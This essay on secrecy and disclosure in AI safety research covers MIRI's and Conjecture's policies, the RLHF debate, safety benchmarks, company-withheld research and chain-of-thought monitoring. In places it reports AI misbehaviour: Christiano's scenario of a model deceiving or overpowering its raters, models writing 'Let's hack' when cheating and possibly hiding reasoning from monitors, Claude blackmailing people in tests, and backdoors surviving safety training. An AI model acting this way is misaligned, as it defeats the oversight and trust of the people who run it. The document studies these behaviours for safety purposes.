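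There is no sign that MIRI's private results reached a frontier developer, or that a developer would have wanted them. Companies went from GPT-2 to far more capable systems using gradient descent, which MIRI had hoped to replace. Soares had expected MIRI's theories to have little influence on capabilities in roughly this situation. Keeping the results private therefore probably made almost no difference to the race, although MIRI could not have been sure of that in 2018.

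### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on AI safety and trained large models, tried a more finely graded approach. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and his colleagues were worried about information that would help anyone build powerful AI sooner. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorted projects into three levels:

- **secret:** only the people on a written list may know about it
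- **private:** members of named groups may know, including groups at other organisations
- **public:** anyone may know

The reason for the lists was that a secret is less likely to stay safe the more people know it. If 30 employees each have a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. With five people at 95% each, it is 77%. Conjecture therefore wanted staff to share secrets only with those who needed to know, and by word of mouth where possible.

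Its definition of dangerous information included new code or theory that would make training faster. It also included the fact that Conjecture was using, or even interested in, a technique that others had already published. Competitors could use that fact to work out which of many published ideas was worth their time, as Bostrom had warned in his essay on information hazards.

Conjecture's policy required any project that might conceivably advance capabilities to begin as secret. Everyone on the project and the coordinator, Leahy, had to agree before it could be downgraded from secret to private. Making it public required the agreement of all its members and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, among others, as one of these outsiders. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job.

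MIRI had mainly decided whether to release a result, while Conjecture also decided who should know about it before release. This let Conjecture work with outsiders without making the work public. But its procedure made release harder as a project grew, since every new member gained a veto. For judging whether an idea was dangerous, the procedure offered only five examples and left the remaining judgment to the coordinator and the project leader.

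Conjecture published these rules so that others could hold it to them, and so that organisations with similar rules could talk more freely to each other. It was open about its governance while keeping its research secret. Outsiders had no way to check whether staff followed the rules, and Conjecture admitted that cooperation between organisations relied mostly on the fear of a ruined reputation.

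### A private library for researchers

People who worked alone had no such arrangements. In September 2022 a researcher writing as porby imagined someone who discovers a technique that makes AI better behaved but also makes training much faster. Publishing it could speed up the race, but telling nobody might waste an advance in safety, and a newcomer to the field doesn't know whom to trust.

*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (porby, 2022) proposed a protected library. Anyone could submit questions, papers or code, but people would need approval to read them, and only a handful could see the most sensitive material. Readers would sign confidentiality contracts. Some readers would also watch for connections, so that two people unknowingly working on the same problem could find each other.

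porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. They thought the library might be useful, but it did not solve a problem that any of them was having, and there were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job of running it. The few people with enough knowledge and trust to do so were busy with research. porby also expected that staff at large organisations would submit only what they would have been willing to publish anyway.

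A reader objected that porby had asked the wrong question, because the library was meant to help the whole field and might be worth having even if no single researcher felt the need for it. The reader suggested that one safety laboratory could instead run a simpler shared workspace where every member could see everything. That would need far less supervision, but by Conjecture's calculation each new member would make a leak more likely.

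Another option was a single organisation where the best researchers could share ideas freely with each other but keep them from outsiders. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* criticised MIRI for not having become that organisation. MIRI had the money and the secrecy rule, but it pursued its own programme and was pessimistic about most approaches that others favoured.

### Why MIRI went public

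Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs in *Time* magazine in March 2023, a week after an open letter by another group had asked for a six-month pause. MIRI soon reorganised itself around that aim, putting policy and communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon (2024), its new chief executive, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. But he also thought the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger, and that governments might now agree to a halt.

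MIRI was at least as worried as it had been in 2018, but it had changed its mind about what could help. A few people can make a scientific discovery in private, but an international ban needs voters, legislators and diplomats who understand the reasons for it. In 2018 Soares had left persuasion to others because he thought MIRI was better at research, and that reason no longer held once MIRI's leaders stopped expecting research to succeed in time.

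The two policies also applied to different kinds of information. MIRI could warn people about the technology without releasing its private research or telling them how to build AI. It deliberately kept some of its technical work secret, and it also held some of its meetings with policymakers in Washington in private.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that training gives an AI goals that nobody chose, and that a system much more capable than humans would pursue those goals at our expense. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Soares had used the same examples in his 2018 announcement. Critics reply that developers, unlike evolution, can examine a system during training and correct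 it.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is meant to change how governments and companies see the AI race. OpenAI's founders joined it because they feared that a rival would control everyone else, but that fear is no reason to race if the winner will die too. However, people who doubt that AI will be uncontrollable may still think the race is worth winning.

MIRI's earlier secrecy makes it harder to convince sceptics. Its leaders say that alignment is extremely difficult, but part of their experience comes from private research, so sceptics have to judge the general argument without seeing what MIRI tried or why it did not work.

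In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts think GPT-4 needed, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Because the parties would not trust each other, inspectors would track the chips and check how their owners used them.

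Publishing the draft let critics find its weak points before governments had to rely on it, though someone who wanted to evade a ban could study them too. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and the United States and China have not reached one. The leading AI companies endorsed slower development in September 2026, a year after the book came out. By then many other people had issued similar warnings, and the companies had their own reasons, so it is impossible to say how much MIRI contributed.

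The draft also addresses the concern that led MIRI to stop publishing in 2018, that its results might turn out to be dangerous. Better algorithms could let developers build dangerous systems with fewer chips, and new ways of spreading training across many small sites could help them evade the inspectors. The agreement would therefore have governments impose a worldwide ban on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

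## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that rivals used to build products

MIRI withheld theories that no developer seems to have wanted. By contrast, other researchers who worried about the dangers of AI published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, and five years later it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Some people who share their worries think RLHF did more to speed up the race than to make AI safe.

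### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward for good results. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well or giving a helpful answer, and a system trained on a crude formula may earn reward in ways its designers never wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the system learn the reward from people instead. They hoped this would help address the problem of AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

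The method has three steps, which developers can repeat:

1. A person compares two samples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices by giving each sample a score.
3. The main system trains by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model, which can judge far more attempts than a person could.

If the reward model gives two samples the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability exp(*r*₁)/[exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)]. Equal scores mean an even chance, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring sample, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues found that people had to keep supplying new comparisons during training, because otherwise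 the system learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

The first experiments used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. They judged less than 1% of what the system did. In other experiments the researchers gave the feedback themselves, and about an hour of it taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. On some tasks, human feedback worked better than the task's programmed reward, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress. This was an early sign that the method could improve performance as well as control.

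Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, tried the method on language models in 2017, but the prototype was not promising. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which got its first results a year later. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which was applied to GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it often failed to do what users asked. When someone requested a story in French about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while the retrained model, InstructGPT, began telling the story.

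OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own answers to train the reward model. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the method made models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and that aligning existing models was currently a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

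The gains in safety were less consistent. When InstructGPT had to work from a given text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, but it was no less biased. When a user told it to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It had improved most at following instructions, which helps safety if the user means well and makes the model easier to sell whatever the user intends.

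The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. An MIT report, *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), lists ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude as systems trained with human feedback.

DeepMind and Anthropic already had people who knew the method. DeepMind employees had helped write the 2017 paper, as had Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind. Publication probably mattered more to companies without such staff, especially publication of the 2022 paper, which described the procedure in detail and showed how little computing it required. By the end of that year, ChatGPT had done more to promote the method than either paper.

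### Christiano's defence

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he defended the work he had done on human feedback between 2017 and 2020.

Before 2017, he recalled, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had little interest in how it might go wrong. A working version let researchers study real failures instead of speculating. It also provided components for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, which might help people supervise AI that knows more than they do. Building it gave safety researchers practice in turning theory into working systems.

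Building products with the method did not require it to be safe enough for very capable AI, and Christiano did not think its simple form was. In an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that a system trained to get high ratings in many situations might work out that it could get the highest ratings by taking control of the rating process. It would then have a reason to deceive or overpower the people rating it.

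Christiano guessed that his work on feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He called these wild guesses, though they roughly agree, since 0.3% of three years is about three days. He reasoned that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to make AI more capable, so any accidental contribution they make to capabilities should also be small.

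He also thought ChatGPT would have caused much the same stir without reinforcement learning, because OpenAI could have trained it to imitate good conversations instead. He attributed most of its success to a convenient free interface and a better underlying model. The public had not noticed how good language models had become, and would have found out by the release of GPT-4.

In his view, other people would have developed the method anyway once it became commercially important. He named John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which specialised in reinforcement learning and built ChatGPT. The 2017 paper supports him on this point. It cites research on learning from human ratings that goes back to at least 2009, and its algorithm follows the same basic approach as one from 2012. Its new contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks, which many others were learning to train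 at the time.

Christiano argued that holding the method back might even have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly. He expected most useful safety research to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous level, so he did not think a delay in the early years would have helped much.

### The critics' reply

One critic answered that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic attributed most of this to human feedback, which they saw as the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and thought the harm exceeded the safety benefit. The critic also asked why, if the method was bound to appear, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set it up independently. They excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff came from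 OpenAI. DeepMind presented Sparrow two months before ChatGPT, but it is not a clear counterexample either because it contributed to the 2017 paper.

Part of this dispute is about how much reinforcement learning adds to imitation. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version of GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. That is a substantial gain, but it does not show that the weaker version would have failed as a product. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its users in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that it had been trained without reinforcement learning. Others replied that Microsoft might just have trained it badly, since earlier models trained by imitation had behaved better.

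Christiano and the critic's estimates came closer together after some argument about what counted as investment in AI. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT shortened the time until powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. The critic was at least as worried about the number of companies in the race as about the lost time, and considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the laboratories then in the lead.

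The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen raised a more radical objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argued that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities while leaving the world just as vulnerable to them. Consumers want AI that does as they ask, so the market will pay for that kind of safety without help from people worried about extinction. Other developers can also use the same techniques to build AI without restrictions. Nielsen cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model so that it was far more helpful for making pandemic agents.

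If Nielsen is right, even an alignment method that works perfectly may do harm. But his argument depends on society being unable to defend itself in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and it gives no reason to think that AI would be less dangerous if developers could not control it at all.

### What a counterfactual estimate needs

Both sides estimated how much the method had accelerated AI, but they also needed to know how much it had accelerated safety research. Suppose that, if nobody publishes a new safety method, a dangerous system will arrive in month 100 and the safety work needed to control it will be ready in month 106, leaving developers with a system they cannot control for six months. Publishing the method would bring a profitable product forward by eight months. The product would attract money, which would bring the dangerous system forward too, though perhaps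 by less than eight months. Publication would also help safety researchers finish sooner.

| Effect of publication | Dangerous system arrives | Safety work is ready | Months without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | Month 100 | Month 106 | 6 |
| System 2 months sooner, safety 5 | Month 98 | Month 101 | 3 |
| System 6 months sooner, safety 5 | Month 94 | Month 101 | 7 |
| System 2 months sooner, safety 1 | Month 98 | Month 105 | 7 |

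The product arrives eight months early in all three cases with publication, but publication helps in only one of them. Publication helps if it brings the safety work forward by more than it brings the dangerous system forward.

Suppose that somebody else would have published the same method fairly soon, so that every effect is half as large. In the good case, the system comes one month sooner and the safety work two and a half, which leaves 4.5 months without control instead of 3. In the case where the system had come six months sooner, the period is now 6.5 months instead of 7. The argument that someone else would have done it therefore reduces both the benefit in the first case and the harm in the second, but doesn't reverse either. Another of Christiano's critics made the similar point that if others would have developed the method anyway, his work had done little harm but also little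 good. Christiano replied that an early start had let researchers move on to the next problem sooner. He also thought safety researchers had pushed the field towards a cleaner method than product teams would have chosen. If so, the benefit may shrink less than the harm.

The figure for safety work also has to account for losses from a faster race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Competition may also draw people and computing power away from safety.

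If the feedback method caused all of ChatGPT's effect, the work would have to bring safety research forward by up to a month to offset the speed-up on Christiano's estimate, or by two to four months on the critic's. Neither estimated how far the work advanced safety research, so resolving their disagreement about the speed-up would not show whether it did more good than harm. A gain of several months seems plausible, since much later alignment research builds on human feedback, but nobody knows how much of that research will matter for the most dangerous systems.

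### Does safety improve along with capability?

It is hard to measure directly how much a safety method helps capabilities, but researchers have better data on whether more capable models do better on safety tests anyway. On tests where they do, a method that raises the score may simply be making models more capable, and companies can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each of 26 chat models, and checked how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their rankings on various safety tests.

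Scores on MT-Bench, a test of whether a model's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge. The capability tests had an average correlation of only about 0.68 with each other, so by this measure the three safety tests were hardly distinct from them. Human feedback trains models on preferences, and people prefer competent answers, so it is unsurprising that the method improved products. But on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse.

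Later studies have mostly looked at how models behave, and found a weaker connection between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation shrank to −0.16 when they enlarged the group to 40 models. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), it went from 0.08 to 0.34. The margins of error are too wide to show that either relationship really changed.

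Comparisons between models from the same company are mixed too. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, but in Gemini 3 the smaller model was more sycophantic. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical test, larger models were safer in all five series compared.

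In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) studied how much more training it takes to correct a fault as models grow. In a pilot on open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a 144-fold range, the computing needed to correct false answers did not grow. The computing needed to correct risky attitudes that models expressed about themselves grew about 11-fold, roughly in proportion to the square root of model size. The result for sycophancy was inconclusive. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Training on a few hundred examples removed it if the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived ordinary safety training at four of the five model sizes.

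These studies compare finished models, so they cannot show the effects of publishing a method. A method can improve a score that is unrelated to capability and still help to sell the product. But the studies do suggest that some kinds of safety depend on deliberate effort. Wang and colleagues found large differences in safety between developers whose models were about equally capable, which would be odd if safety were just a by-product of capability. Publishing a method for finding hidden backdoors therefore looks more useful than publishing another way to make answers more accurate, since developers will work on accuracy anyway.

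### Publishing a safety method today

Bostrom approved of sharing safety techniques, except those that reveal much other information. With human feedback, the safety technique itself improved the product. The nearest equivalent now may be a method that keeps AI agents reliably on task for days at a time. It would make them safer to leave unsupervised, and customers would pay a great deal for it.

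*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes limiting such spillover through a common fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured overlap with capabilities is below a threshold. The threshold can be looser if dangerous systems are far off, and has to be stricter if a lot of safety work remains. However, the measure comes from Ren and colleagues, and it describes tests better than it describes methods. A more direct check would be to train the same model with and without the new method and report the effects on both capability and safety.

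*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of its dual-use risks. Its main concern is that better control over AI also helps people who want to misuse it. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, but it likewise opposes a halt to the research, arguing that badly aligned systems already do harm and will do more as they gain autonomy.

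An assessment of this kind would have been easy for InstructGPT, because its results made its commercial value plain. In 2017 an assessment would probably have missed the method's commercial value, since the experiments used backflips and Atari games and the first attempt with language models had disappointed. Early research is the hardest to judge, as Soares said when he explained MIRI's secrecy. Authors can at least repeat the assessment before each later paper, when they know more and can still leave out details that would mainly help a product team.

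Selective disclosure is less useful for safety methods like this one than for other sensitive information. A safety method protects people only if the companies building the most capable AI adopt it, and those same companies could use it to go faster. Keeping it from the public might stop new competitors from catching up, but it would not slow the leaders. They would need a reason to use the gain for safety, such as a law or agreement that holds all of them to a higher standard.

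## Safety research that AI companies keep to themselves

OpenAI published its work on human feedback, and its rivals used it. But current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said that some of the companies' safety research goes unpublished, though they disagree about how much and why. The companies share some warnings with each other in confidence. Laws now require them to publish part of what they know about the risks of their models.

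### What the staff have said

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and that "most of the work which is done isn't published". The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* includes his account and two other named ones. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research on existential risk, though he added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who had left the company, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

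These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because French-Owen was describing all safety work, much of which consists of running filters and catching abuse, while Gao was describing a small part of it. Adler's experience shows that there was pressure, but not how often it stopped a paper. An unnamed former policy researcher told the essay's author that getting approval had become harder over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution.

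The evidence about DeepMind comes mainly from an April 2025 *Financial Times* report. TNW's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report was based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers altogether. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, one current researcher could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today.

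Seven sources are good evidence that the rules became stricter, but weaker evidence that safety research is being withheld, because the embargo depends on a paper's strategic value and the examples mostly concern capabilities and product comparisons. DeepMind has also published a paper of about 100 pages on its approach to making artificial general intelligence safe.

The testimony about Anthropic is the thinnest and the most favourable. In late 2023 a prominent employee told the essay's author that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but did not publish everything. Another researcher said more recently that staff were "generally very free to publish things" and weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both are anonymous and had reason to speak well of their employer. Anthropic has published unflattering results,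 such as Claude blackmailing people in tests, which supports their accounts to some extent.

None of these people gave a figure, and outsiders have no list of finished studies to compare with the published ones. The essay's author was confident that the companies keep some safety research internal but much less sure why, and thought ordinary reasons probably explain most of it.

### Three groups of motives

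The possible reasons for withholding research fall into three groups.

- **Protective:** the research might speed up AI development, or show attackers how to defeat the safeguards of a model already in use. An early result might cause a false alarm. Some researchers also worry that future models will read about misbehaving AI in their training data and imitate it.
- **Practical:** a good paper takes weeks to write, and staff are busy with the next release. Much useful safety work is engineering that adds little to published methods, so nobody thinks it worth a paper.
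- **Self-interested:** a company may want to be known as the only safe one, or to comply with future rules before its rivals can. It may hide a safety technique that is too expensive to use, so that nobody can ask why it doesn't use it. It may also want to avoid headlines about a problem it has not solved.

An outsider who sees only that a paper is missing cannot tell these apart. Each group should leave a different pattern, though.

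| Motive | What stays unpublished | Who may still see it | What ends the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | Dangerous details, whether or not they embarrass the company | Evaluators, governments and sometimes rivals with the same flaw | A repair, or the spread of the knowledge by other routes |
| Practical | Minor and unfinished work of every kind | Almost anyone who asks | Spare time, or a lower standard for publication |
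| Self-interested | Work that embarrasses the company or gives it an edge | Nobody who could use it or publicise it | A change in what is good for business |

DeepMind's embargo fits the third row best. A six-month delay preserves a head start, but it doesn't make dangerous knowledge safe unless the company uses the time to fix something. The third row also best fits the claim, reported in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others. DeepMind reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's image is a less likely motive there, because publishing that research might have made Google look better. DeepMind may have wanted to keep the weaknesses from attackers, or to avoid provoking OpenAI into publishing weaknesses in Google's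 models.

An auditor with access to a company's records could compare how often it publishes safety studies that reflect well on it and studies that reflect badly. Suppose a company finishes 25 flattering studies and 15 unflattering ones in a year, and publishes 20 of the first kind and three of the second. The publication rates are 80% and 20%. Lack of time alone would not explain that gap, since it would hold back both kinds about equally. The auditor would still have to check whether the unflattering studies were more dangerous to publish, since a study that exposes a weakness often shows how to exploit it. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests audits of this kind under a confidentiality agreement, so that a company could show, without releasing the research, that it was not hoarding it.

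Dual-use research is the hardest case, because a company can have both a protective and a selfish reason to keep it secret. If a company hides a method because it would speed up AI development, but uses it to train its own next model, it has protected its lead as well as the public. The best test of its motive is whether it later uses that lead to proceed more cautiously.

How much a company gains by keeping safety research to itself depends on the kind of safety. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files. But one reader of the essay argued that they have little reason to pay extra for a lower risk of human extinction, because everyone shares that benefit whichever supplier a customer chooses. The essay's author replied that the two kinds of safety often overlap. For example, a model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks is a warning of worse to come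 and also costs the customer money.

Bad publicity gives a company a reason to hide research on catastrophic risks even when customers would not pay for the solution. After Anthropic published the blackmail results, many news articles vilified Claude. One commenter thought the coverage punished Anthropic for being the only company to publish such research. Another blamed Anthropic's presentation of the results. Either way, a rival's communications department could conclude that saying nothing is safer.

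When companies keep safety research to themselves, one may release a model that another knew how to make safer. They also duplicate each other's work, and independent researchers may neglect an obvious problem because they assume the companies are already working on it. Secrecy may have one advantage, which is that a company unable to copy its rivals' safety work has to employ people who understand the subject, and they may apply it better than a team following someone else's paper.

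### What self-driving car companies do with crash data

Better evidence of the competitive motive comes from the self-driving car industry. In *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve company employees who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. These records could help every company make its cars safer, but companies rarely share more than the law requires.

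The interviews pointed to two obstacles to sharing crash data. First, a company chooses, labels and stores the data to suit its own machine-learning system, so the data can reveal how the system works. Preparing the data is also expensive, and sharing it causes disputes even between teams in the same company. Second, employees believed that knowledge about safety is a private asset that gives their company an edge. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes one who called data "the new gold" because whoever finds the solutions first is first to market. Another employee found it crazy that so many cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over.

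Twelve interviews cannot show how common this attitude is. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a self-driving car company generally has to show a regulator that its cars are safe before it can carry passengers, while AI developers have mostly been free to release models without such proof. If governments start to demand proof, knowing how to provide it will become more valuable, and companies will have more reason to keep that knowledge from rivals. Stricter rules could therefore increase hoarding unless they also require some sharing.

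Existing reporting rules for self-driving cars also show how little a legal minimum can achieve. Sandhaus and colleagues found that even the most comprehensive public collections of crash records lacked the exact time of the crash, the car's speed at that moment and detailed data on its movements. They suggested a shared simulation of dangerous road situations, where companies could show each other what had gone wrong without revealing how their cars dealt with it. The equivalent in AI would be to share a test that models fail while keeping secret the training method that fixes the failure.

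### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers have a private channel for something similar. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists:

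- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around safeguards
- threats from people who try to steal models or tamper with them
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn under its information-sharing agreement only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes, including better monitoring, testing and safety research. This restriction should stop a company from copying a rival's work into a product, but the company would still know that the rival's model had reached a new level. In terms of the race models, the agreement gives knowledge of dangerous capabilities to the companies that might race harder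 because of it.

The three categories do not include general methods for making models behave as intended, or a company's plans and rate of progress. Members do share some solutions. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions "enhanced safety protocols" along with collections of jailbreaks. The agreement mainly covers warnings, though, which are easier for rivals to share because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's, and a disaster involving any model would hurt them all. But a method that makes a model more reliable is worth more to a company if its rivals don't have it.

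The public, independent researchers and companies outside the Forum, such as xAI and DeepSeek, cannot see what members share. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it might share with governments and planned to try the arrangement with other frontier developers. The full agreement is not public either, so outsiders do not know whether a member faces consequences for withholding a discovery. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no counts or cases that anyone could check.

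The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear legal penalties or the loss of a competitive advantage, and that joining a sharing scheme should not create a duty to report to regulators. This is the usual argument for candour in private, and it is plausible, though it also suits companies that would rather not report.

Members have since used the channel for more commercial purposes. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese companies that train cheap imitations on the output of American models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The imitations are a security concern because they may lack safeguards, but they also affect the companies' earnings. US officials have estimated that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Nobody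 outside the Forum can tell how much of the information its members now share is about public safety rather than protecting their sales.

In August 2026 a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed a broader scheme, an exchange for confidential reports of AI failures and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). No single supplier would control the exchange's findings, and it could publish tests and advice based on them. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because these incidents seldom become public otherwise.

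### A public request to keep reasoning readable

In July 2025 about 40 researchers, many of them from competing companies, took the opposite approach and publicly asked every developer for the same restraint. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers to preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, a useful accident of current AI design. The researchers worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, among other places, but signed as individuals, without committing their employers.

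Reasoning models write out their thoughts, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second AI system can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models planning to cheat have sometimes written "Let's hack". The text should be informative when a task is hard, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can perform only so many steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. If it needs more steps, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. A simple misdeed may not require this, and a model might learn to disguise what it writes, so the method catches only some misbehaviour.

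Developers can easily destroy this window into a model's reasoning. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. They can also adopt a design that lets the model do long reasoning without writing it down. Such designs may be more efficient or more capable, so a company that avoids them could fall behind in the AI race.

Korbak and colleagues asked fairly little of developers. They recommended creating tests of how well others can monitor a model's reasoning, publishing the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and considering them when deciding what to train and release. Any company that chose a less readable design was asked to record the decision, but they made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. If the public could read embarrassing reasoning, companies would be under pressure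 to train models to reason politely, which would make the text less honest.

Developers did much of the measuring and reporting. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025) proposed inexpensive tests. OpenAI said it would report how well its models could control their own reasoning, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and cited its existing commitment not to train directly on the reasoning text. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. OpenAI had published its own warning about the problem before the joint paper, so it might have done some of this anyway.

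Avoiding the harmful kind of training proved harder. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error, which also affected two other models, had let its reward system see the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the company for the mistake and praised it for reporting it. Redwood thought that checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed the problem. At a rate of 8%, the chance that none of the 100 would be affected is about 0.02%.

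OpenAI found a similar error in its own training and showed Redwood Research a draft of its report before publication. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees that the error probably did little damage, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. OpenAI also answered the reviewer's most important questions in the published version, so sharing the draft privately improved what the public eventually saw.

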